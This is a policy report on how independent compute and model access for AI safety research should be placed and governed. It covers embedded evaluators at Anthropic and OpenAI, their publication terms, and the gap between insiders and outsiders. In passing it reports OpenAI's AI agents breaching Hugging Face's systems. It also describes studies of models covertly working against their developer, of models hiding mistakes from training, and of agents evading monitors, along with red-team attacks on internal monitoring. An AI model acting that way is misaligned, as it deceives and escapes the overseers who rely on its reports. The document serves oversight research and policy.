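# Where independent compute for AI safety research should be located and controlled

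## What safety researchers use compute for, and what independence means

Compute means the specialised chips, and time on them, used to train, run and study AI models. AI safety researchers study how to keep those models from causing harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. Much of this research happens at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers at universities, nonprofits and public institutes do the rest, and few of them own much compute. They buy a few machines, rent, apply to a public programme or take what a developer offers. Whoever supplies the compute can delay it, attach conditions to it or take it away, so a funder who pays for it is also choosing who will hold that power.

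### Chips, weights and model services

The usual AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first designed it for computer graphics, but it suits AI because it can do many calculations in parallel. Google makes its own alternative, the tensor processing unit. One chip can run a small model, but larger jobs need a cluster, which is many chips in one place, joined by a fast network so that they can share a single calculation. The organisation that operates the chips, called the host, usually measures their use in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour.

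What a model has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "training" for adjusting the weights over a large body of data, "fine-tuning" for further training on extra data for a narrower purpose, and "inference" for running the finished model to get an answer. A researcher who has the weights can run the model, look inside it and change it. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and offer the model as a service, usually through an application programming interface (API). The user's program sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back, and the developer can log, filter or refuse the exchange. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards (Bengio and colleagues, 2026).

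Some safety researchers run evaluations, which systematically test what a model can do and how it behaves. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's output in terms of its inner workings, and alignment researchers try to make models act in line with human intentions. Others test safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a user can do with a model), often by trying to get past them.

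### Four uses of compute

These lines of work use compute in four ways, which differ in whether the researcher needs chips, a developer's permission, or both.

| Use | Does the researcher need chips? | Does a developer have to permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong models as research labour | No, if the model is closed | Yes, if the model is closed |
| Studying a closed model | No | Yes, and the permission sets the range of experiments |
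| Studying or altering an open-weight model | Yes, more for larger models | No, beyond the terms of the licence |
| Training a model from scratch | Yes, and the need climbs steeply with size | No |

Using a model as labour means having it do part of the research, such as writing code for an experiment or sorting thousands of transcripts. The practice predates current coding agents. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane noted in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (2022) that researchers had already tried using OpenAI's GPT-3 to label data. The model doing the work may differ from the model under study, so a group that studies only open-weight models can still come to rely on a closed one for its daily work.

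Studying a closed model costs very little, because the developer has already paid for the training. Anderljung and colleagues estimated the cost of Abid's 2021 study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. The study probably took fewer than 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and as many answers of the same length. At OpenAI's price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, that comes to about $24, and they set $100 as a safe upper bound. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $4.6 million. But the developer decides what the service returns. A basic API returns text. Researchers could also fine-tune the model, or analyse its inner workings remotely without receiving the weights, but only if the developer builds those forms of access and opens them to outsiders. Safeguards can also get in the way of safety research, because a researcher testing whether a model will help with a weapon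 has to send much the same requests that the safeguards exist to block.

Researchers using an open-weight model don't need its developer to grant them access. For example, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), cited in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), studied how to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which hold even when an opponent can alter the model's weights. Such experiments require changing the model, so a service that only returns text can't support them. The constraint is hardware, because the model has to fit in the chips' memory. In the survey reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), one respondent complained that without links between a university's machines, it was hard to fit a model with more than 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns, whose count is the usual measure of its size).

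Researchers can train a model from scratch to study where a behaviour comes from. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, wanted to stop models from giving users instructions for bioweapons. Its director, Stella Biderman, described the work to the American news programme Marketplace. Commercial frontier models are all too closed for this sort of experiment, so EleutherAI built its own. One possible solution, used in *Deep Ignorance*, is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which researchers can only try if they control training from the start.

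The compute needed to train a model depends almost entirely on the model's size. EleutherAI's one-billion-parameter Pythia-1B originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. Khandelwal and colleagues measured training speeds with better-optimised software and calculated that four A100s, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, could repeat the training in 18 days, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia would take the same four chips 170 days. Bengio and colleagues report that a leading general-purpose system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. No academic budget reaches that, and a finding from a one-billion-parameter model may not hold for a frontier model.

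### How much compute each side has

Academic researchers piece together compute from several sources. A US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop report, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), lists workstations in individual labs, campus clusters with queues, supercomputers at other universities, internships that bring access to a company's machines, and paid APIs. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 people at 35 institutions, who could typically use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time. Some waited two or three days for a slot, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing, meaning chips rented over the internet. The survey is small, dates from April 2024, and spread by word of mouth and social media, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relies on it to describe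 the field.

Institutions have more compute than individual researchers, but not enough to change the comparison. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told Marketplace that even the best-resourced universities typically have a few hundred advanced GPUs. Switzerland is an exception, with a national initiative that planned 10,000 Nvidia H100s for its universities. Public programmes also provide some support. The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

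Nonprofits seldom publish how much compute they have. Some use a shared cluster, such as the one the Center for AI Safety set up for outside researchers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, received $600,000 for its compute budget from the funder Coefficient Giving in July 2026, according to its *Funders* page. If it spent all of that renting H100s at $2 an hour each, a little under the going rate in late 2024, it could keep about 34 chips running for a year.

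The developers' holdings are on another scale. Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, which convert each kind of chip into H100s by the number of calculations it can do per second on paper. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use, H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
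| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had roughly 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, and the five developers together probably had less than half. The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million chips then in operation by Epoch AI's main estimate. But if new chips take six months to come into service instead of three, the total falls to about 12 million and the share rises to 51%. The five developers' share has probably grown since, because OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

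About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users, but the half that went to research and development is still thousands of times what a well-equipped university has. This gap is fairly new. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) examined 650 notable models and found that academic labs produced around 65% of the most compute-intensive ones in the early 2010s. In 2025, industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

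The compute gap limits some safety research more than others. The GPT-3 study cost a hundred dollars, and eight GPUs are enough for a good deal of work on small open-weight models. More chips would help most with research on large open-weight models and with training from scratch. They would not help a researcher who needs a closed model and cannot get access to it. That problem is the model access gap, the difference between the models a developer's own staff can use and those outsiders can use.

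### Location, ownership and control

The independence of a compute cluster depends on three things: where the chips are, who owns and operates them, and who decides what runs on them. Location determines which country's courts have jurisdiction over the chips and which grid powers them. The owner can end a lease or raise the rent. The allocator, the person or body that picks the projects, may own no hardware.

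The location and owner of a data centre do not always indicate whose research it serves. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for it and part of a neighbouring site. The chips are in Memphis, Tennessee, and belong to xAI, a rival developer that is now part of SpaceX, but Anthropic decides what to run on them.

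The same split occurs at a much smaller scale. A safety researcher in one state may win time on a supercomputer run by a university in another state, after a review that a federal agency pays for. Running a developer's model on a machine also does not give the developer control of the machine. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may be unable to switch that capacity to research.

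A placement is an arrangement for compute that specifies the site, the owner and operator, and the terms of use. Project selection needs to be considered separately, because a funder can put chips in an excellent place and still let a committee with an interest in the results choose the projects.

### Four dependences

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty for countries and regions as the ability to design, operate and control AI systems "without excessive reliance on external actors". The definition applies fairly well to a research group, but it depends on what counts as "excessive", since no group in this field makes its own chips and hardly any train their own frontier models. A more useful approach is to list the outsiders who could stop or influence the work and ask what each could do, how quickly, and what the group could still run the next day.

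Most people think of dependence as dependence on a developer. Biderman told Marketplace that she believes in research that needs no "buy-in, assistance or funding" from the big technology companies. She reasons that a company may prefer not to publish findings that could bring regulation or liability, as happened with tobacco and lung cancer. A developer can also change its leadership, its priorities or its view of a particular critic. Biderman's own organisation runs on grants and donated cloud services, so it does not need developers' approval but still depends on donors' goodwill.

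A government can withhold money, steer it towards its own agenda or restrict who may use the hardware. Export controls, the rules against supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, are the bluntest of these tools. Ordinary budgeting can do as much harm, even when total funding doesn't fall. According to Allen and Taufer, the NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year although its total funding held steady, and the share of applications that succeeded fell from 26% to 19%.

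Researchers also depend on access to frontier models, which they can lose even if they keep all their chips. A developer may retire a model halfway through a study, tighten its safeguards or close an account. The best protection is to download the weights of an open-weight model. Researchers can then keep studying that model and can use it in place of closed models to carry out research tasks. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged open-weight models such as DeepSeek's to be "not too far behind in quality". Downloaded weights don't help researchers who need to study a particular closed model.

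The last dependence is on the market, which can reduce a group's compute without anyone intending harm. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was Anthropic's and OpenAI's demand for chips. A group renewing its rental contract on a fixed grant would have lost almost a quarter of its compute. Supply is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owning 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

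One company can be the source of several of these dependences. Google trains frontier models, owned around a quarter of all AI compute at the end of 2025, and devotes about half of its capacity to its cloud business. A group that leaves a developer's research programme to rent chips from Google still depends on a developer, now as a paying customer.

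## Working inside a frontier developer

Unlike most outside researchers, safety researchers inside a frontier developer can work with its unreleased models, the data that trained them, records of their behaviour and the engineers who can explain them. The developer also supplies the chips. But it decides who comes in, what they may look at, how long they stay and how much of their evidence they can publish. The company that hosts the researchers and allocates their compute is often also the subject of their research.

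### Employees, fellows and embedded evaluators

Employees do most of the safety research inside developers. They can work with a model throughout its development and ask for large amounts of compute, though they compete with every other team for it. The company sets their priorities, reviews their papers before publication and can dismiss them.

Fellowships bring in researchers for a few months but don't always give them access to the developer's own machines. Anthropic's Fellows Program pays people outside the company to do safety research with its staff as mentors. In its calls for applications, Anthropic has said that fellows mainly use public APIs and open-weight models, and it has advertised a compute budget of about $15,000 a month for each fellow, enough to run about ten H100s continuously at $2 an hour each. The money and supervision are useful, but a fellow on these terms gets little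 access that a university group couldn't also arrange.

An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation whose staff work inside a developer with access close to that of employees. Anthropic argued for this arrangement in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk to employees directly. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

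OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers could study early versions of models, in some cases with safeguards removed, but they needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Under the contracts, even the outputs of an unreleased model were confidential. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later got much more access in a pilot with four developers that led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The developers shared their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which are the text a model writes as it works through a problem. METR still needed the developers' approval to publish non-public information.

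Longer stays became a public issue after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another safety nonprofit, investigated the breach. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site and ended up with six. There was too much material to review themselves in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

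In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then also promised outsiders "employee-like access". Both companies accepted a looser obligation to work with independent assessors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of pledges by AI companies.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the first of these agreements on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes that access as roughly equal to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, and sets out the three tiers that Anthropic is developing for evaluators:

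| Tier | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrowly scoped investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions it can challenge in public |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is due to test models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up this kind of evaluation.

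Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network) are off limits even to METR. The first two exclusions hinder safety research fairly little, since a risk assessor seldom needs to know what a customer typed or a lawyer advised. Withholding architecture matters more, because an interpretability researcher needs to know how a model's parts fit together before trying to explain what they compute, and a design change can be the reason a new model is much stronger than the last. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic sometimes shares architectural details after an internal approval. Boero also reports that the six evaluators are walled off from their METR colleagues, which protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people at METR able to check the evaluators' interpretation of the evidence.

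Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute those in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. A public dispute can embarrass the company but doesn't restore the missing evidence.

Anthropic granted the right to publish without approval only after negotiation. Reuters reported, in the story CNA carried, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access. An evaluator with less standing than METR might not have got the same terms.

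### The four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate assignment:

| Assessor | What it will study | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to |
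| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

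Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months to examine four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developer, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Testing the first claim requires material that no API provides. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists the relevant code and datasets, records of training runs with the rewards the model received, and the ability to query checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. By comparing checkpoints, a researcher may find when a behaviour appeared and which rewards preceded it.

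OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed claims, models and periods. It can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI draws up the list. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That rule would discourage the employees an investigator most wants to hear from. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

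METR's assignment covers a chosen run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints and read the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's admission that the assignment is narrower than the broad survey METR had outlined. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second, broader study of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but not yet on its scope.

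Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and some of their own tools. They can also read raw chains of thought, selected evaluations and many transcripts of earlier tests. OpenAI vets the staff beforehand, provides the devices and pays for the compute, but pays Transluce nothing. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

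Transluce also says its access is not "employee-like". The two sides plan to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

Goodfire's assignment is closer to technical help than to an audit. Its interpretability researchers will analyse models during training so that OpenAI's staff can fix any problems the analysis reveals, and will publish some lessons along the way. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make the models safer, but a funder shouldn't count it as independent scrutiny.

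Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. The projects are useful and quite specific research collaborations, but they fall well short of what Altman promised, as Transluce's own description of its access shows for at least one of the four.

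### What evaluators can publish

The publication terms at OpenAI are looser than those in the 2025 contracts. Apollo will write two reports with its own methods and conclusions, and Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI can still request redactions of confidential information and publication delays.

Two further restrictions could matter more than either of those. Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Without that attestation, if an engineer told Apollo about a serious monitoring failure, Apollo would have to find evidence of it in the files it is allowed to open before publishing it. Transluce can publish results only on released models, although outsiders have no other way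 to study the internal ones. If it finds deception in an internal model, the unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, but the finding won't be made public.

A report METR published on 5 November 2026 gives the best evidence of how redaction works in practice. METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The project began before the embedding agreement and ran on different terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

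According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish these findings even though it was about to sell shares to the public.

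METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the supporting evidence METR found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered, so METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what had sped up the research could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. The argument is reasonable but hard to test from outside, because only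 people who have seen the evidence can judge how useful it would be to a competitor.

Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the methods for judging whether an AI system might try to escape human control are unsettled, and that companies don't make standardised claims an auditor could verify. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because accountants share rules about what the books should contain. AI evaluators have no comparable rules, so their conclusions depend heavily on their own judgment, and other researchers need the evidence in order to argue with them. Redaction therefore does more damage to this young science than it would to an established one.

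Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access. According to its list of updates, METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But each outsider with a login gives thieves another possible way in, and the weights of an unreleased model would be very valuable to them.

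### Competition for chips inside the company

Safety researchers at a company with a million chips don't necessarily get to use them. The best-documented case is the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured to that date, over the following four years.

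The pledge covered a fixed stock of compute while OpenAI's supply was growing quickly, so the team's share of the total would have shrunk every year. OpenAI also didn't specify whether the team would get the full 20% each year or a quarter of that amount. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs.

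Developers don't normally publish what share of their compute goes to safety, so an assumption has to stand in for data. Suppose that a developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 45% into serving customers and 5% into safety. Applied to Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025, that split would give:

| Use | Assumed share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 595,000 |
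| Serving customers | 45% | 535,500 |
| Safety research | 5% | 59,500 |

Even this small share would be about 1,750 times the 34 chips that Epoch AI's compute grant could rent. If the assumption is roughly right, developers could do far more safety research than any funder could pay for elsewhere.

On the same figures, an ordinary fluctuation in customer demand could also use up most of the safety share. Suppose customers' use rises by a tenth before new chips arrive, so the company needs another 4.5% of its total compute to serve them. If all of it comes from capability research, that research loses 9% of its compute and safety loses none. If both kinds of research give up the same proportion, safety falls from 5% of the total to about 4.6%. If managers protect capability research and take all 4.5% from safety, safety is left with 0.5%, or about 6,000 H100-equivalents.

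The assumption doesn't determine which of these a real company would choose. Customers bring in revenue and capability research brings in future customers, so a safety team needs a senior defender or a binding rule to secure its compute. Fortune reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team didn't get the compute it had been publicly promised, even though a company co-founder helped lead it.

Embedded evaluators share the developer's compute. OpenAI has promised Apollo and Transluce the compute they need for independent testing, but the parties could disagree about how much that is. An agreement that set a number of GPU-hours and a deadline for providing them would protect evaluators better.

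### The dismissals at OpenAI

By late November 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Two of them were Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

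Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access the week Balesni left. Balesni asked colleagues why the negotiations were happening, given that Altman had already promised ongoing, employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators. In Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which draws on NPR's reporting, Korbak objects that the new programme treats auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. All three researchers regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

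These accounts can both be true, because employees can break a confidentiality rule and still be right that the company is giving auditors too little. The public evidence doesn't establish whether the three broke such a rule. Either way, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs over information passed to outside evaluators will be careful about what they tell the next evaluators, particularly when the company has listed who may speak. Evaluators rely on such employees to tell them which files to ask for.

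A researcher dismissed by a frontier developer also loses access to its models, its data and usually their own unpublished results. An outside group that loses its rented chips can take its code and downloaded weights to another cloud provider.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A developer's dispute with a third party can also disrupt the work of people who depend on the developer. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted permission to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military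 contractors. The Treasury and the State Department were among the agencies that dropped Claude.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation. Within those few weeks, a federal research team that used Claude to write code or sort transcripts would have had to stop, find a replacement and check that its results still held. Universities that do military research also had reason to worry, because they are contractors.

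The evaluators inside Anthropic seem to have continued their work. METR published a review of the company's sabotage risk report on 12 March and the results of three weeks spent attacking its internal monitoring systems on 26 March. It published a further review in May and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The dispute affected those who used Claude under federal authority, but METR's record shows no sign that it interrupted research on the models themselves. An evaluator that had federal funding, or that needed Anthropic and the Pentagon to cooperate, might have had a harder time.

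### When the access is worth the dependence

Outsiders have found things inside developers that they could not have found elsewhere, however many GPUs they rented. METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, then spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and found more. METR could judge that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration only because it had seen a private version and the underlying data.

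They were also findings about a particular company's systems and conduct. A funder should accept this placement for questions of that kind, such as whether training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, whether the monitors catch an agent that tries to evade them, or whether the company is following its own safety policy. For a general question, such as how neural networks learn to deceive, a researcher can often start with open-weight models instead, publish everything and let others repeat the experiment.

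Evaluators can't easily bargain away the developer's control, because Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that offends one of them has few other developers to turn to. Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its work, but it accepts free tokens (model use that is normally charged for) from the companies it evaluates and uses them in its own research and engineering. This is a mild form of the operational dependence Anthropic warns against, even though METR has the strongest position of any evaluator in the field.

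A group negotiating to work inside a developer can still reduce the risk by asking for the terms METR had at Anthropic, which were no veto over findings, narrow redactions and the right to contest those redactions publicly. Transluce's promise to publish every refused request is also worth copying, because it exposes a developer's obstruction without revealing secrets. The agreement should also fix the amount of compute and the length of the stay, and let the evaluators speak privately to any willing employee. If a developer won't allow immediate publication of results on internal models, the group should at least secure a date after which it can publish them.

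None of this makes a developer's compute independent. A funder that backs an embedded team should pay separately for the team's staff and tools, and for enough hardware for it to keep working between assignments. Transluce's access ends after six weeks, and the follow-on in 2027 depends on terms OpenAI has not yet agreed to.

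## Getting frontier models without working inside a developer

Hardware that a funder buys for a safety group can run only models whose weights the group can download. This excludes closed models such as Claude and GPT-6, however many chips the funder buys. A researcher with a laptop and a paid account can start using a closed model the same day.

A research group whose compute sits outside a developer therefore depends on two suppliers, one for chips and one for models. Either can independently raise its prices or withdraw. Moving the chips to a friendlier host or country protects the group only from the chip supplier. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2022, when the United States was planning its national AI research resource. They wanted researchers to be able to spend public compute budgets on models hosted by other organisations, and suggested paying developers to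 take part. They expected private companies to be especially hard to persuade.

### The argument for model access parity

Nardo (2026) argued in *Model access for third-parties* that closing the model access gap should be one of the outside safety community's top priorities for the following 6 to 12 months. Nardo calls a small gap "model access parity" and thinks achieving it might be worth more than a tenfold increase in outside staff. The argument concerns access for safety researchers, auditors and similar groups, not the general public, governments or rival developers. The paper lists five possible causes of a gap, starting with the one Nardo expects to be most severe.

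A developer may never release its best model, or may release it only to chosen partners. In June 2026 Anthropic was supplying Claude Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that run critical software. Safety groups with excellent security still didn't qualify, and a US export order that month made nationality an obstacle too. Nardo thought it plausible, with perhaps a 10% chance, that this would be the last generation of models anyone could buy. That hasn't happened so far, as OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the later model is the first OpenAI has released that meets the company's own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

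Even a model that goes on sale reaches the developer's staff first. OpenAI's researchers were using GPT-6 Astra by 20 August at the latest. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reported that a limited set of customers got it on 3 September, at least two weeks later, with wider release over the following days. Nardo expects such lags to grow as governments get more involved in release decisions and models need more vetting.

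The third cause is safeguards that bind customers but not staff. The fourth is cost, along with limits on how much a customer may use. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* prices the model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which is less per token than GPT-3 cost. But agents use far more tokens than a simple question and answer. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* puts the average cost of a benchmark task at $2.75 with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would cost $27,500, while the 10,000 prompts in the GPT-3 bias study cost about $24. Nardo expects prices to rise further but thinks philanthropists could cover them, especially if they save and invest for the purpose.

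Finally, outsiders may be unable to fine-tune the model for their own work. Nardo doubts that this matters much for a group that wants to use the model as labour, since the developer will already have trained it extensively on coding and similar tasks.

### What a lag of three or six months would cost

Nardo estimates the damage using a forecast from the AI Futures Project. The forecast expresses progress as uplift, meaning how many times faster software research goes with AI than without it. The last two columns of the table below show the insiders' uplift divided by the outsiders'.

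| Date and forecast stage | Insiders' uplift | Outsiders' uplift, 3 months behind | Outsiders' uplift, 6 months behind | Gap at 3 months | Gap at 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028, automated coder | 2.8× | 2×? | 1.5×? | 1.4× | 1.9× |
| February 2029, AI that outperforms top experts | 84× | 9× | 3.3× | 9× | 25× |
| May 2029, superintelligence | 1,700× | 84× | 9× | 20× | 189× |

The question marks are Nardo's. The gap widens because the forecast is superexponential, meaning that its growth rate keeps rising. If U(T) is the uplift from the best model at time T and d is the lag, insiders are ahead by a factor of U(T) / U(T − d). If uplift doubled every three months, a three-month lag would always put insiders ahead by a factor of two. In this forecast, uplift multiplies by about 9 in the three months to February 2029 and by about 20 in the next three, so the same lag gives insiders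 a larger lead each time.

The table depends on that acceleration and on a lag that stays between three and six months. It also assumes that outsiders' work speeds up as much as software research does. Nardo thinks it won't, so the table probably overstates the loss. Nardo summarizes the gap as growing from 2 times to 60 times. Even with equal access to models, an outside group with 34 chips wouldn't get an uplift of 84, because it would have too few chips to test most of its AI researchers' ideas, while a developer can test them on a million.

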